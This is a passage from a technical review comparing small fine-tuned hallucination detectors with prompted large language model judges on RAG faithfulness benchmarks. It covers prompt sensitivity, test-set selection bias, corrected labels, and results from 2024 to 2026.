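Jacovi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o varied with the prompt. About 87% of the answers in their test were fully grounded in the source.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | Ungrounded answers missed | Grounded answers flagged | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions | 98% | 1% | 84% | 47% |
| One verdict on the whole answer | 94% | 1% | 85% | 52% |
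| Strict JSON | 32% | 17% | 81% | 70% |
| Strict JSON, then a second check | 18% | 39% | 64% | 58% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4o accepted almost every answer as grounded. Its accuracy was still higher than with the strict JSON prompt, because most answers were grounded. However, the error rates imply a balanced accuracy of 50% with the first prompt and 75% with the strict JSON prompt. A researcher who tried only the first prompt could have concluded that GPT-4o can't detect hallucinations.

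The best prompt also differed between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the strict JSON prompt, at 71%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% with that prompt but 70% with a phrase-level one. Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts for each model using the same answers on which they report scores, so the top scores are probably a little too high.

Newer models are still sensitive to the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) compared the older prompt with a slightly modified one on 320 answers. The modified prompt reduced the share of grounded answers that GPT-5 accepted from 93% to 73%, but GPT-5 caught more of the ungrounded ones, and its macro F1 rose from 62% to 65%. The same change lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's macro F1 from 63% to 51%. No combination of model and prompt scored above 65.3%.

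In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested three designs on four sets of summaries. The table gives the average balanced accuracy. The last column gives results for Luo and colleagues' prompt when the model reasons before its verdict. o3-mini-high is OpenAI's o3-mini reasoning model set to high reasoning effort.

| Judge | Ragas claims | FACTS JSON | Reasoning first |
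|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini-high | 72.1% | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters | 72.3% | 74.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 70.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 65.4% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 67.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

Splitting the summary into claims helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama a great deal, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama did the splitting. The larger judges all did better with at least one of the whole-summary prompts than with claim splitting. One possible reason is that errors on separate claims add up. If one rejected claim is enough to flag an answer, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, with independent errors, will flag 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% of correct answers that contain twelve claims.

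An automatically improved prompt still needs testing, because the changes can make the judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) wrote a careful prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, added three examples that the model had misjudged, and then ran the result through Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, F1 was 61.7% with the handwritten prompt, 62.8% with the examples and 53.8% after the tool's changes. Those changes made the judge flag more answers as hallucinated, so recall rose to 96% while precision fell from 49% to 37%.

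The researchers also tested the prompts on TRIVIA+, their own set of answers, some of which have much longer sources. On sources over 5,000 characters, F1 was 62.1% with the handwritten prompt and 53.5% with the tool's version. On sources under 1,000 characters, the scores were almost equal, at 71.2% and 70.1%. A prompt that works on short passages may therefore do badly on long documents.

### FaithBench and the cost of selecting hard cases

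Prompted judges and small detectors both did badly on the FaithBench test set, partly because of how Bao and colleagues built it. They started with the passages used in a public leaderboard run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software. The leaderboard ranks language models by how often they hallucinate when summarising. Some of its passages are designed to induce hallucinations, such as a text that combines facts about two unrelated people in the same profession.

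Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on ten models' summaries of each passage. Three were the fine-tuned models True-NLI, TrueTeacher and Vectara's own HHEM-2.1-Open. The other two were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo with Luo and colleagues' reasoning prompt. They ranked the passages by how many of the ten summaries the detectors disagreed on and kept the top 115, each with at least seven such summaries. They then dropped passages with noisy text or specialised sports vocabulary. The first version had 66 passages. Tamber and colleagues describe a set of 75 articles, or 750 summaries.

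Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported phrases, with two or three people reading each summary. They called a hallucination "benign" if it was true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept, "questionable" if people might disagree that it was one, and "unwanted" otherwise. Agreement in the first round was sometimes no better than chance, but rose considerably after the annotators discussed their differences. Tamber and colleagues classified each summary by the most severe label that a majority gave it, and counted 396 as unwanted, 67 as questionable, 84 as benign and 203 as fully consistent.

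In the 2024 paper, no detector did much better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo had the highest balanced accuracy, at 57.7%, followed by GPT-4o at 56.3%. The three versions of MiniCheck scored between 50.5% and 55.0%, HHEM-2.1-Open scored 51.4%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 44.9%.

Building a test set from summaries on which detectors disagree pushes those detectors' scores towards 50%, however good they are. If two detectors each judge 900 of 1,000 summaries correctly and never make the same mistake, they disagree on 200 summaries, and each is wrong on 100 of them. Both therefore score 50% on a test set made from those 200. A third detector that is also 90% accurate, with errors unrelated to theirs, would still score about 90%. When five detectors split three to two, either two or three of them are wrong.

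GPT-4o and HHEM-2.1-Open were therefore at a disadvantage against MiniCheck, which was not used to select the summaries. GPT-4-Turbo may have been too, if it makes mistakes similar to GPT-4o's. But MiniCheck also scored close to 50%, so the summaries must be hard for other reasons. Bao and colleagues warn that their ranking of detectors applies only to challenging cases.

A later test by Tamber and colleagues roughly indicates the size of the penalty. They excluded the benign and questionable summaries, which raised scores generally. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.6% when given whole summaries, as in the selection, and 66.7% when given one claim at a time. On the other three datasets, splitting summaries into claims lowered its average by about three points. Selection can't explain the whole jump on FaithBench, because AlignScore also gained 12.5 points there from splitting, and it wasn't used to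 choose the articles. GPT-4o's scores differed less, at 62.5% with the prompt used in the selection and 65.9% with the JSON prompt. The highest score for any judge without examples was 68.8%, from o3-mini-high with the JSON prompt.

### Showing the judge annotated summaries of the same article

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced in the same paper, uses the ten summaries of each article. The prompt for judging one summary includes the other nine, along with the phrases that people marked in them, the label for each phrase and the related parts of the source. With these annotations, the balanced accuracy of o3-mini-high rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. The model caught 322 of the 396 unwanted cases and accepted 176 of the 203 consistent ones. GPT-4o reached 79.5%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen reached 71.9%, higher than any larger judge scored without annotations, but the 8-billion-parameter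 Llama stayed at 61%.

Tamber and colleagues did the same with RAGTruth, where six models had answered each prompt, and found a gain there as well as on FaithBench. Scores for o3-mini-high rose from 75.1% with the JSON prompt to 85.1% on descriptions of business records, from 81.6% to 85.4% on question answering, and from 80.3% to 84.9% on summaries.

The annotations could help by showing how strict the annotators were and by identifying mistakes that several models make about the same article. If three annotated summaries contain the same wrong date, the judge hardly needs to find that error itself. Chen and colleagues' three examples, which came from other sources, made almost no difference, which suggests that identifying shared mistakes matters more. But their test used a different judge and fewer examples, and few-shot examples have helped judges on ClearFacts, a test set with corrected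 labels. Nine annotated summaries of *different* articles would be a better control.

To judge a summary, FaithJudge needs people to have annotated other summaries of the same article. This is practical for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same fixed articles. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten FaithBench models ordered six pairs differently from the human ranking, compared with sixteen for the ranking based on HHEM. Annotation is impractical for a live RAG system, which retrieves new passages for every question. The 84.0% is therefore not evidence that a prompted judge would outperform a small detector in a live RAG system, because FaithJudge had annotations that the detectors in the comparison lacked.

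### Judges that return only a probability

The judges in these FaithBench tests are from 2025 or earlier. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which choose from a fixed set of options and return a probability for each without generating text. Liu and colleagues tested five of them against gpt-6-sol, which does generate text, on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. Two of the five, pplx from Perplexity and clef from Cloudflare, are cheap to run but have 27 billion parameters, which is not small by the standards of this field.

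| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated answers missed | Supported answers flagged | Total cost | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 82.7% | 31% | 3% | $0.09 | 0.34 |
| gpt-6-sol | 82.7% | 6% | 29% | $10.97 | 2.00 |
| jev | 82.5% | 21% | 14% | $0.22 | 0.28 |
| d1 | 75.8% | 41% | 7% | $0.18 | 0.32 |
| clef | 68.2% | 60% | 3% | $1.09 | 0.62 |
| gpt-6-luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | $0.44 | 0.26 |

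The top two, Pplx and Gpt-6-sol, have the same balanced accuracy but make opposite mistakes. Pplx rarely flags a supported answer but misses almost a third of the hallucinated ones. It caught 96% of hallucinated answers with three or more marked phrases, but only 57% of those with one. Gpt-6-sol caught 91% of the answers with one marked phrase but also flagged more than a quarter of the supported answers. GPT-4-turbo had a much stronger tendency to flag supported answers on RAGTruth.

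Changing the threshold could make these error rates more similar, but only if the probabilities are informative enough. Across the five kinds of error that Liu and colleagues studied, gpt-6-sol assigned at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions and to 69% of its mistakes. Pplx's confidence was more useful. When pplx passed its least confident cases to jev, the pair reached 84.6%, about two points above gpt-6-sol at a small fraction of the cost. The researchers chose the share of cases to pass on using the same answers they tested the pair on, but choosing it on separate answers lowered the result by at most half a point.

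This comparison doesn't show how well gpt-6-sol can do. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each kind of error and asked for only a verdict and a probability, so the model could not write out its reasoning first. They note that they didn't test how much the results depend on the prompt. Decision models are sensitive to the prompt: in *Just Ask Jev* (2026), jev's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.788 with a generic question and 0.880 with one specifically about faithfulness. The wording mattered less on LLM-AggreFact and another set of summaries, where the best generic and specific questions differed by no more than 0.03.

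### What a fair prompted baseline needs

A paper that compares its new detector with a prompted model should first give the model the rule used to label the data. Liu and colleagues' prompt does this well by counting an unsupported claim as an error even if it might be true, and by excluding omissions, refusals and formatting problems. A prompt that leaves such cases open makes the judge guess how to classify them. Valjakka and colleagues used human labels that measured factual correctness. When they changed the rule in the prompt from faithfulness to factual correctness, the verdicts agreed better with those labels for most combinations of judge and answering model.

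The judge should also get a comparable share of the labelled data. If the small model trains on 15,000 examples and tunes its threshold on more, the researchers can use some of those examples to choose among several prompts for each judge, including at least one that allows reasoning before the verdict. They should then test the chosen prompt on separate answers. The comparison should also include annotated examples if both detectors can use them and they would exist in practice. A judge that gives a probability needs a tuned threshold if the small model has one. If the judge gives only yes or no, the paper should report missed hallucinations and false alarms separately.

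The choice of judge also matters. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models, so a model should not be the only judge of its own answers. A result for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 applies only to that model with the prompt used, so it doesn't show what current models can do.

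## How have small fine-tuned models scored against large prompted ones?

In 2024 a detector with 770 million parameters scored within a point of GPT-4, one of the strongest general models of the time. Several later papers report a tie or a narrow win for a small model. Most of the general models in those papers are now old, and a detector that kept up with GPT-4 won't necessarily keep up with GPT-6. Some of the small models also had the advantage of training on the same dataset that supplied the test, while others had never seen that kind of text.

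### MiniCheck against GPT-4

The 2024 result comes from *MiniCheck* and covers the ten datasets then in LLM-AggreFact. The general models received a version of Luo and colleagues' prompt that contained no worked examples.

| Detector | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Not published | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | 770 million | 74.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not published | 74.1% |
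| Mistral Large | Not published | 73.4% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 72.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | Not published | 70.7% |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not published | 69.6% |
| Gemini Pro | Not published | 66.2% |

Even the smaller MiniCheck scored three points higher than GPT-3.5. MiniCheck nearly tied with GPT-4 on average, but the results varied considerably by dataset. GPT-4 led on six datasets and MiniCheck on four. GPT-4's largest lead, 8.2 points, was on WiCE, which pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the pages they cite, so GPT-4 would have been a much better choice for checking encyclopedia articles. MiniCheck's largest lead, 7.0 points, was on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from search engines' answers.

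GPT-4 contributed to MiniCheck's score by writing much of its training data and helping to label it. The result shows that a small model can learn most of what GPT-4 could do on this task, but not that it could have done so without a large model. Splitting each claim into atomic facts raised GPT-4's score only to 75.6%, so a more elaborate procedure of that kind would not have changed how the two models compare.

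The benchmark later gained a public leaderboard and an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, so the leaderboard's averages are not comparable with those in the table. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the first model to lead it was Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and the GPT-4 models of the time. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-MiniCheck* gives the model's score as 77.4%, compared with 71.8% for Vectara's HHEM 2.1. Bespoke Labs trained it on synthetic examples from Llama-3.1-405B, and the leaderboard's maintainers credit its success to careful selection of that data. This specialised model beat the best general ones, but at 7 billion parameters it was nine times the size of the largest MiniCheck in the 2024 paper.

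### RAGTruth, with and without its training data

The small models' lead over GPT-4 looks much larger on RAGTruth. The table combines results for whole answers from Belyi and colleagues and *LettuceDetect*. Some rows for general models originally come from Niu and colleagues.

| Detector | Parameters | Trained on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | Not published | No | 37.1% | 92.3% | 52.9% |
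| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | Not published | No | 46.9% | 97.9% | 63.4% |
| Luna | 440 million | No | 52.7% | 86.1% | 65.4% |
| LettuceDetect, base | 150 million | Yes | 76.6% | 75.5% | 76.1% |
| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 13 billion | Yes | 76.9% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| LettuceDetect, large | 396 million | Yes | 80.4% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| RAG-HAT (Llama-3, fine-tuned) | 8 billion | Yes | 87.3% | 80.8% | 83.9% |

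Luna is the fairest test of a small model on unfamiliar material because it was trained only on question answering and never on RAGTruth. With a tuned threshold, it beat GPT-4-turbo on RAGTruth by two points overall. It scored higher on question answering and summaries but lower on descriptions of business records (75.9% to 78.3%).

A program that flagged every description as containing a hallucination could also have scored 78.3%. GPT-4-turbo had a recall of 100% on these descriptions and a precision of 64.3%. By Yamada and Arase's counts, between 543 and 579 of the 900 descriptions in the test set contain a hallucination, so GPT-4-turbo must have flagged at least 94% of all the descriptions.

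The detectors trained on RAGTruth did far better. The smaller LettuceDetect model scored almost 11 points above Luna with about a third of the parameters, and the larger one slightly outscored a fine-tuned Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters. The larger model also had the highest published score for marking the hallucinated phrases themselves, with an F1 of 58.9% against 52.7% for the fine-tuned Llama-2 and 28.3% for GPT-4-turbo, although its developers had to write their own scoring program for this comparison. GPT-4-turbo had only a prompt, while LettuceDetect and the fine-tuned Llama-2 had trained on thousands of answers from the same six language models and three kinds of task as the test set, along with the annotators' decisions about what counted as a hallucination.

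### A narrow win over GPT-4o

Yamada and Arase compared their detector with a newer model, GPT-4o. The detector, a 125-million-parameter RoBERTa model trained on RAGTruth with the triplet loss, scored slightly higher on overall F1.

| F1 on RAGTruth | Question answering | Business records | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa with triplet loss | 60.4% | 85.5% | 41.4% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.5% | 75.7% | 63.6% | 68.8% |

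GPT-4o missed more hallucinated answers and the small detector wrongly flagged more supported ones, a difference the overall scores don't show. GPT-4o had a precision of 86.3% and a recall of 57.3%, while the small detector had 59.8% and 83.1%. The test used 2,208 answers, 901 of them hallucinated, so GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 6% of the supported answers and the small detector about 39%. Balanced accuracy was therefore 75.5% for GPT-4o and 72.3% for the small detector, the reverse of their order on the overall scores. The small detector was also better at catching answers with only a few hallucinated words, but this may be because it flags more answers in general.

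The small detector did worst on summaries, where GPT-4o led by 22 points. Yamada and Arase suspect that a model of this size can't compare a long article with a short summary in enough detail. A simpler explanation may be that the detector never read the end of many articles, since RoBERTa accepts about 512 tokens and the average RAGTruth example has 801 by the count in *LettuceDetect*. The larger LettuceDetect model, which reads the whole source, had an F1 of 59.7% on RAGTruth summaries.

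GPT-4o also had a poor prompt. It had to judge whether the text included a hallucination, without a definition of the word, and could output only a 1 or a 0. On summaries, its precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 74%. Tamber and colleagues got 85.1% from GPT-4o on RAGTruth summaries by letting it reason before answering. The two sets of summaries are not identical, but the 11-point difference is much larger than either detector's winning margin.

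### Four sets of summaries

Tamber and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of 2025, using four datasets, which were FaithBench, the RAGTruth summaries, TofuEval's meeting summaries, and a part of AggreFact with summaries by older fine-tuned models. The table gives average balanced accuracy. For whole summaries, it shows each general model's score with the better of its two prompts.

| Detector | Parameters | Whole summaries | Split into claims |
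|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned* | | | |
| AlignScore | 355 million | 58.3% | 65.2% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa) | 355 million | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| *Prompted* | | | |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 58.6% | 67.8% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 7 billion | 65.7% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 75.3% | 70.8% |
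| o3-mini-high | Not published | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | Not published | 77.4% | 73.0% |

HHEM-2.1-Open, the smallest model in the test, did as well on whole summaries as a prompted Qwen more than 60 times its size, and seven points better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama. It scored nearly 12 points lower than GPT-4o. Without FaithBench, the gap with GPT-4o is slightly larger, with HHEM averaging 70.1% and GPT-4o 82.4% on the other three datasets. The gap therefore isn't explained by FaithBench's use of HHEM as one of the detectors to pick its articles.

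HHEM's training data included the RAGTruth training set, but HHEM scored only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, where GPT-4o scored 85.1%. So training on RAGTruth doesn't guarantee that a small model will make gains as large as LettuceDetect's on that benchmark.

Splitting summaries into claims improved the scores of the three smallest fine-tuned detectors in the table. MiniCheck gained more than six points to reach 68.8%, as expected of a detector built to check single sentences. But reaching that score also requires running the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that split the summaries.

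Bespoke-MiniCheck scored close to the two open models of 70 billion parameters but 3.9 points below GPT-4o, although it had led the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard a few months earlier. Both rankings can be right, since LLM-AggreFact consists mostly of single sentences, while this test used whole summaries and a prompt that let GPT-4o reason before answering.

### Can the source answer the question at all?

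*Small Encoders Can Rival Large Decoders in Detecting Groundedness* (Abbes, Prato and colleagues, 2025) tested a related task in which the detector isn't given an answer to check. It reads a question and a source, and decides whether the source contains enough information to answer the question. A RAG system would run this check before the expensive model writes anything, so that it can search again or decline to answer if the passages don't contain the answer.

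The task helps prevent hallucinations, but it doesn't replace checking the answer. The ultrasound passage in RAGTruth gives the best time for pictures, so it would pass the test, but the model still got the weeks wrong.

Abbes and colleagues used two question sets, SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA, that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. They also used two search datasets, TREC-COVID (biomedical papers) and Touché (arguments about controversial topics), in which the detector decides whether a document is relevant to a query. They fine-tuned nine encoders and three Llama models on each dataset, repeating the training with five random seeds.

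The prompted models had 20 prompts for the question sets and 20 for the search sets, mostly paraphrases of one another. A typical prompt is "Is the question answerable from the context provided?" followed by a request for yes or no. None includes an example or an instruction to reason. Wording affected the smaller Llama models more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

| Accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TREC-COVID | Touché |
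|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned* | | | | |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.2% | 88.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| ModernBERT-base | 86.4% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 81.3% |
| Nomic-BERT | 79.8% | 88.1% | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 91.1% | 92.3% | 75.5% | 86.1% |
| *Prompted* | | | | |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 55.2% | 55.3% | 37.5% | 40.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 81.9% | 79.4% | 73.8% | 75.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.5% | 98.1% | 76.1% | 84.9% |
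| Claude 3.5 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 79.2% | 85.4% |

RoBERTa-large and ModernBERT-base beat the prompted Llama-3 8B on all four datasets, by up to ten points. The paper describes the encoders' accuracy as "comparable" to that of Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o, which understates their lead over the prompted Llama.

Abbes and colleagues write that the large models' results are within about 10% of the best encoders'. This is true of the accuracies, but GPT-4o made less than half as many errors as the best encoder on two of the datasets. On SQuAD 2.0, GPT-4o made 45 errors per 1,000 questions and RoBERTa-large made 98. On NewsQA, GPT-4o made 19 and ModernBERT made 108, more than five times as many. The best encoder came close to GPT-4o only on TREC-COVID, where it was 0.2 points behind, though Claude 3.5 was about three points ahead of both.

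These figures also overstate how well the encoders would do in practice, because a different one is best on almost every dataset and an operator has to choose one. RoBERTa-large averages 83.4% over the four datasets, compared with 88.7% for GPT-4o, even though the encoders had training examples from every dataset and GPT-4o had none.

Abbes and colleagues suggest that encoders suit this task because it resembles matching a question to a passage with a similar meaning, which may explain why they did so much better than a prompted Llama. But when the researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same examples, it beat the best encoder on three of the four datasets. Much of the encoders' advantage over the prompted Llama therefore came from fine-tuning.

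### Where the current models stand

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that decision models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard by 15 November 2026. Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max led with 79.5%, followed by Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider (78.7%), TypeSafe's Jev (78.7%) and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%). The first three have 27 billion parameters each, and TypeSafe and Liquid AI don't publish the sizes of their models. Decision models don't fit neatly into either group, because they return no text, like classifiers, but need an instruction and answer questions on any subject, like prompted language models.

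Among the leaders, the best model with fewer than 10 billion parameters is a 9-billion-parameter nimble, which scores 77.8%. Bespoke Labs' own 7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.4 points lower two years earlier.

Hobbs and Hinson also tested an unnamed general-purpose frontier model, one of the most capable then available. It scored 79.6% with a single prompt on a sample of 2,992 claims, 272 from each dataset. Two unnamed decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8% on the same claims. Hobbs and Hinson are the founders of a company that sells GauntletScore, which combines all three models. GauntletScore scored 80.0% on the sample, but the difference from the frontier model alone was not statistically significant.

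No small encoder appears in the leaderboard's top places or in this sample. But MiniCheck's 2024 scores cover ten of the same eleven datasets, all except RAGTruth, so the scores on those ten allow a reasonable comparison.

| Balanced accuracy | MiniCheck, 770 million (2024) | GPT-4 (2024) | nimble-v4-max, 27 billion (2026) | Frontier model (2026, sample) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 69.9% | 66.7% | 67.6% | 75.0% |
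| One-sentence news summaries (AggreFact-XSum) | 74.3% | 76.5% | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| Interviews (TofuEval-MediaS) | 73.6% | 71.4% | 73.3% | 76.8% |
| Meetings (TofuEval-MeetB) | 77.3% | 79.9% | 82.4% | 82.0% |
| WiCE | 72.2% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 80.7% |
| REVEAL | 86.2% | 87.8% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| ClaimVerify | 74.6% | 67.6% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.7% | 79.9% | 80.2% | 78.3% |
| ExpertQA | 59.0% | 59.2% | 60.4% | 60.3% |
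| LFQA | 85.2% | 83.1% | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| Average of ten | 74.7% | 75.3% | 78.4% | 78.7% |

MiniCheck was 0.6 points behind GPT-4 and is 4.0 points behind the frontier model of 2026, which scores higher on all ten datasets, though some of those differences are within sampling noise. The four-point gap is real but modest, given how much general models improved in other respects between 2024 and 2026. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to questions written by specialists, no detector in the table scores above about 60%. Since such different models all stop at the same level, the labels may be part of the problem.

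The DeBERTa version of FactCG, a small encoder, scores 70.1% on AggreFact-CNN, the highest of any single model on the leaderboard. The six systems with the best averages score between 63.9% and 67.8% on this dataset. The frontier model's score of 75.0% is not on the leaderboard. The dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching or missing a single one changes a detector's balanced accuracy by almost one percentage point.

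Combining many small prompted models doesn't close the gap with large ones either. Hobbs and Hinson cite RAIM, a 2026 system that combines the verdicts of ten open models of 4 to 9 billion parameters and scored about 2.9 points below a frontier judge on eight faithfulness tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the danger of small samples

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each dataset in LLM-AggreFact. Jev had a balanced accuracy of 73.3%, and Astra had 73.8% at low reasoning effort and 74.1% at high effort. The 95% interval for the difference between Jev and Astra at low effort runs from 5.6 points in Astra's favour to 4.5 points in Jev's.

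Astra's 73.8% and MiniCheck's 74.7% don't show that a small model from 2024 beats GPT-6, because the two were tested on different claims. Astra's sample evidently gives lower scores, since Jev scores 78.7% on the full leaderboard test, more than five points above its result on this sample. The sample is also uneven. It has only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth, so one mistake on them lowers that dataset's score by 12.5 points and the overall average by more than a point. On 45 claims from ExpertQA, Astra scored 46.1%, which is worse than guessing.

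Do Rosario and Atef ran the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck on the same claims, which would have provided the direct comparison that is missing elsewhere. Their adaptation of the program scored far below all the others. They excluded it because they couldn't tell whether the model or their adaptation caused the low score.

In the study, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims and Astra only 14.1%, a difference that remained significant after correcting for multiple tests. Balanced accuracy hides this difference because Astra also rejected more of the supported claims. The prompt forbade Astra from reasoning in its output, and at low effort it used no hidden reasoning on 407 of the 495 claims. At high effort, it used a median of 21 hidden reasoning tokens, about the length of a sentence. Astra might do better with a prompt that encourages it to work through the evidence.

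### A small encoder level with a 2026 model

One indirect comparison on RAGTruth favours a small encoder. Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 82.7% for gpt-6-sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 models, on 2,675 RAGTruth answers. *LettuceDetect* doesn't report balanced accuracy, but it can be estimated from the reported precision and recall and the share of hallucinated answers in the test set, which is about 35%. The larger LettuceDetect model has a recall of 78.1% and a precision of 80.4%, so it wrongly flags about 10% of the supported answers and has a balanced accuracy of about 84%.

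LettuceDetect, a 396-million-parameter encoder from early 2025, scores about the same as gpt-6-sol, a general model from 2026, on the dataset LettuceDetect was trained on. LettuceDetect misses 22% of the hallucinated answers and gpt-6-sol only 6%, but gpt-6-sol wrongly flags 29% of the supported ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the two tests may not have used the same answers, and gpt-6-sol had to classify each one without writing out any reasoning.

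### Which general models do the small ones beat?

For each main comparison, the table gives the small model's score minus the general model's, rounded to whole points. The scores are balanced accuracy, except in the two rows from Abbes and colleagues, which use accuracy.

| General model, prompted | Small fine-tuned model | Test | Small model trained on the test's dataset | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
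| GPT-3.5 | MiniCheck, 770 million | LLM-AggreFact | No | +5 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | RoBERTa-large | Answerable questions and relevant documents | Yes | +6 |
| GPT-4 | MiniCheck, 770 million | LLM-AggreFact | No | −1 |
| GPT-4o | RoBERTa with triplet loss | RAGTruth | Yes | −3 |
| GPT-4o | RoBERTa-large | Answerable questions and relevant documents | Yes | −5 |
| GPT-4o | HHEM-2.1-Open | Four sets of summaries | One of the four | −12 |
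| Unnamed frontier model, 2026 | MiniCheck, 770 million | LLM-AggreFact | No | −4 |
| gpt-6-sol | LettuceDetect, large | RAGTruth | Yes | +1 |

Small fine-tuned models beat GPT-3.5 and usually beat prompted models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They roughly matched the 2024 versions of GPT-4. They have mostly lost to GPT-4o and later models, by margins that depend at least as much on the test and the small model as on how new the prompted model is.

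LettuceDetect is the exception. Training on the test's own dataset can't fully explain its result, since three of the small models that lost to GPT-4o were also trained on at least part of the datasets they were tested on. LettuceDetect was also trained with labels for individual phrases and could process every source in full. The prompted model in the last row was tested with only one prompt and no room to reason. Nobody has published a test of the same encoder against a frontier model with both a well-chosen prompt and room to reason.

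## Do those scores survive corrected labels and harder reasoning?

Every score so far measures agreement with labels, and some of those labels are wrong. When a detector is right and the label is wrong, the detector's answer is counted as an error. Wrong labels affect some detectors' scores more than others, so correcting them can change which detector scores highest.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Verifying the Verifiers*, using 1,749 claims from 14 public benchmarks. Eleven are the datasets in LLM-AggreFact. The others are SciFact, which contains scientific claims; Hover, whose claims need evidence from several Wikipedia articles; and CoverBench, which includes claims about financial tables and JSON data. A language model first removed about 42% of the examples because their claims could not be checked as written, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where it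 is unclear what "this" refers to. A program removed another 3% because they copied the source almost word for word.

### Finding the wrong labels

Reviewing every claim by hand would have taken too long, so Seo and colleagues used language models to select claims whose labels might be wrong. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3.1-405B) labeled each claim and gave a rationale. For 40% of the claims, at least one model's label differed from the human label. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the rationale for the differing label covered every part of the claim, supported the label, and was sound at each step. Human reviewers examined only the 344 claims where the rationale passed all three checks.

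Two of the researchers read each of the 344 cases, spending about four minutes on a typical one. They decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable. If both found the model right and nothing debatable, they changed the label, as they did for 117 claims (6.7% of the whole set). They found the model wrong in 68 cases and classed the other 159 (9.1%) as ambiguous, including one that depends on whether the reader knows that the Red Devils are Manchester United.

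The ambiguous claims form a test set called GrayFacts, and the remaining 1,590 form another called ClearFacts. Most of the disputed labels had been "unsupported". The number of unsupported claims fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported ones rose slightly. The number of unsupported claims from AggreFact-CNN fell from 47 to 21.

Seo and colleagues point out that the 16% of wrong or ambiguous labels comes from data they had already filtered and rebalanced, so it is not an estimate for the original benchmarks. The correction helps explain the low scores on ExpertQA, where no detector in the earlier comparison got much above 60%. On the ExpertQA claims in ClearFacts, OpenAI's o1 has a macro F1 of 83.8% and MiniCheck 78.8%. Some of that improvement comes from the filter, which rejected 63 of 100 ExpertQA claims in a trial.

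### MiniCheck falls from second to fifth

The MiniCheck in this test is Bespoke Labs' 7-billion-parameter version. The general models received a prompt without examples. The last column covers only the claims that came from LLM-AggreFact.

| Macro F1 | Original labels | ClearFacts | Change | ClearFacts, LLM-AggreFact claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0% | 86.0% | +10.0 | 88.1% |
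| MiniCheck, 7 billion | 73.4% | 81.2% | +7.8 | 86.7% |
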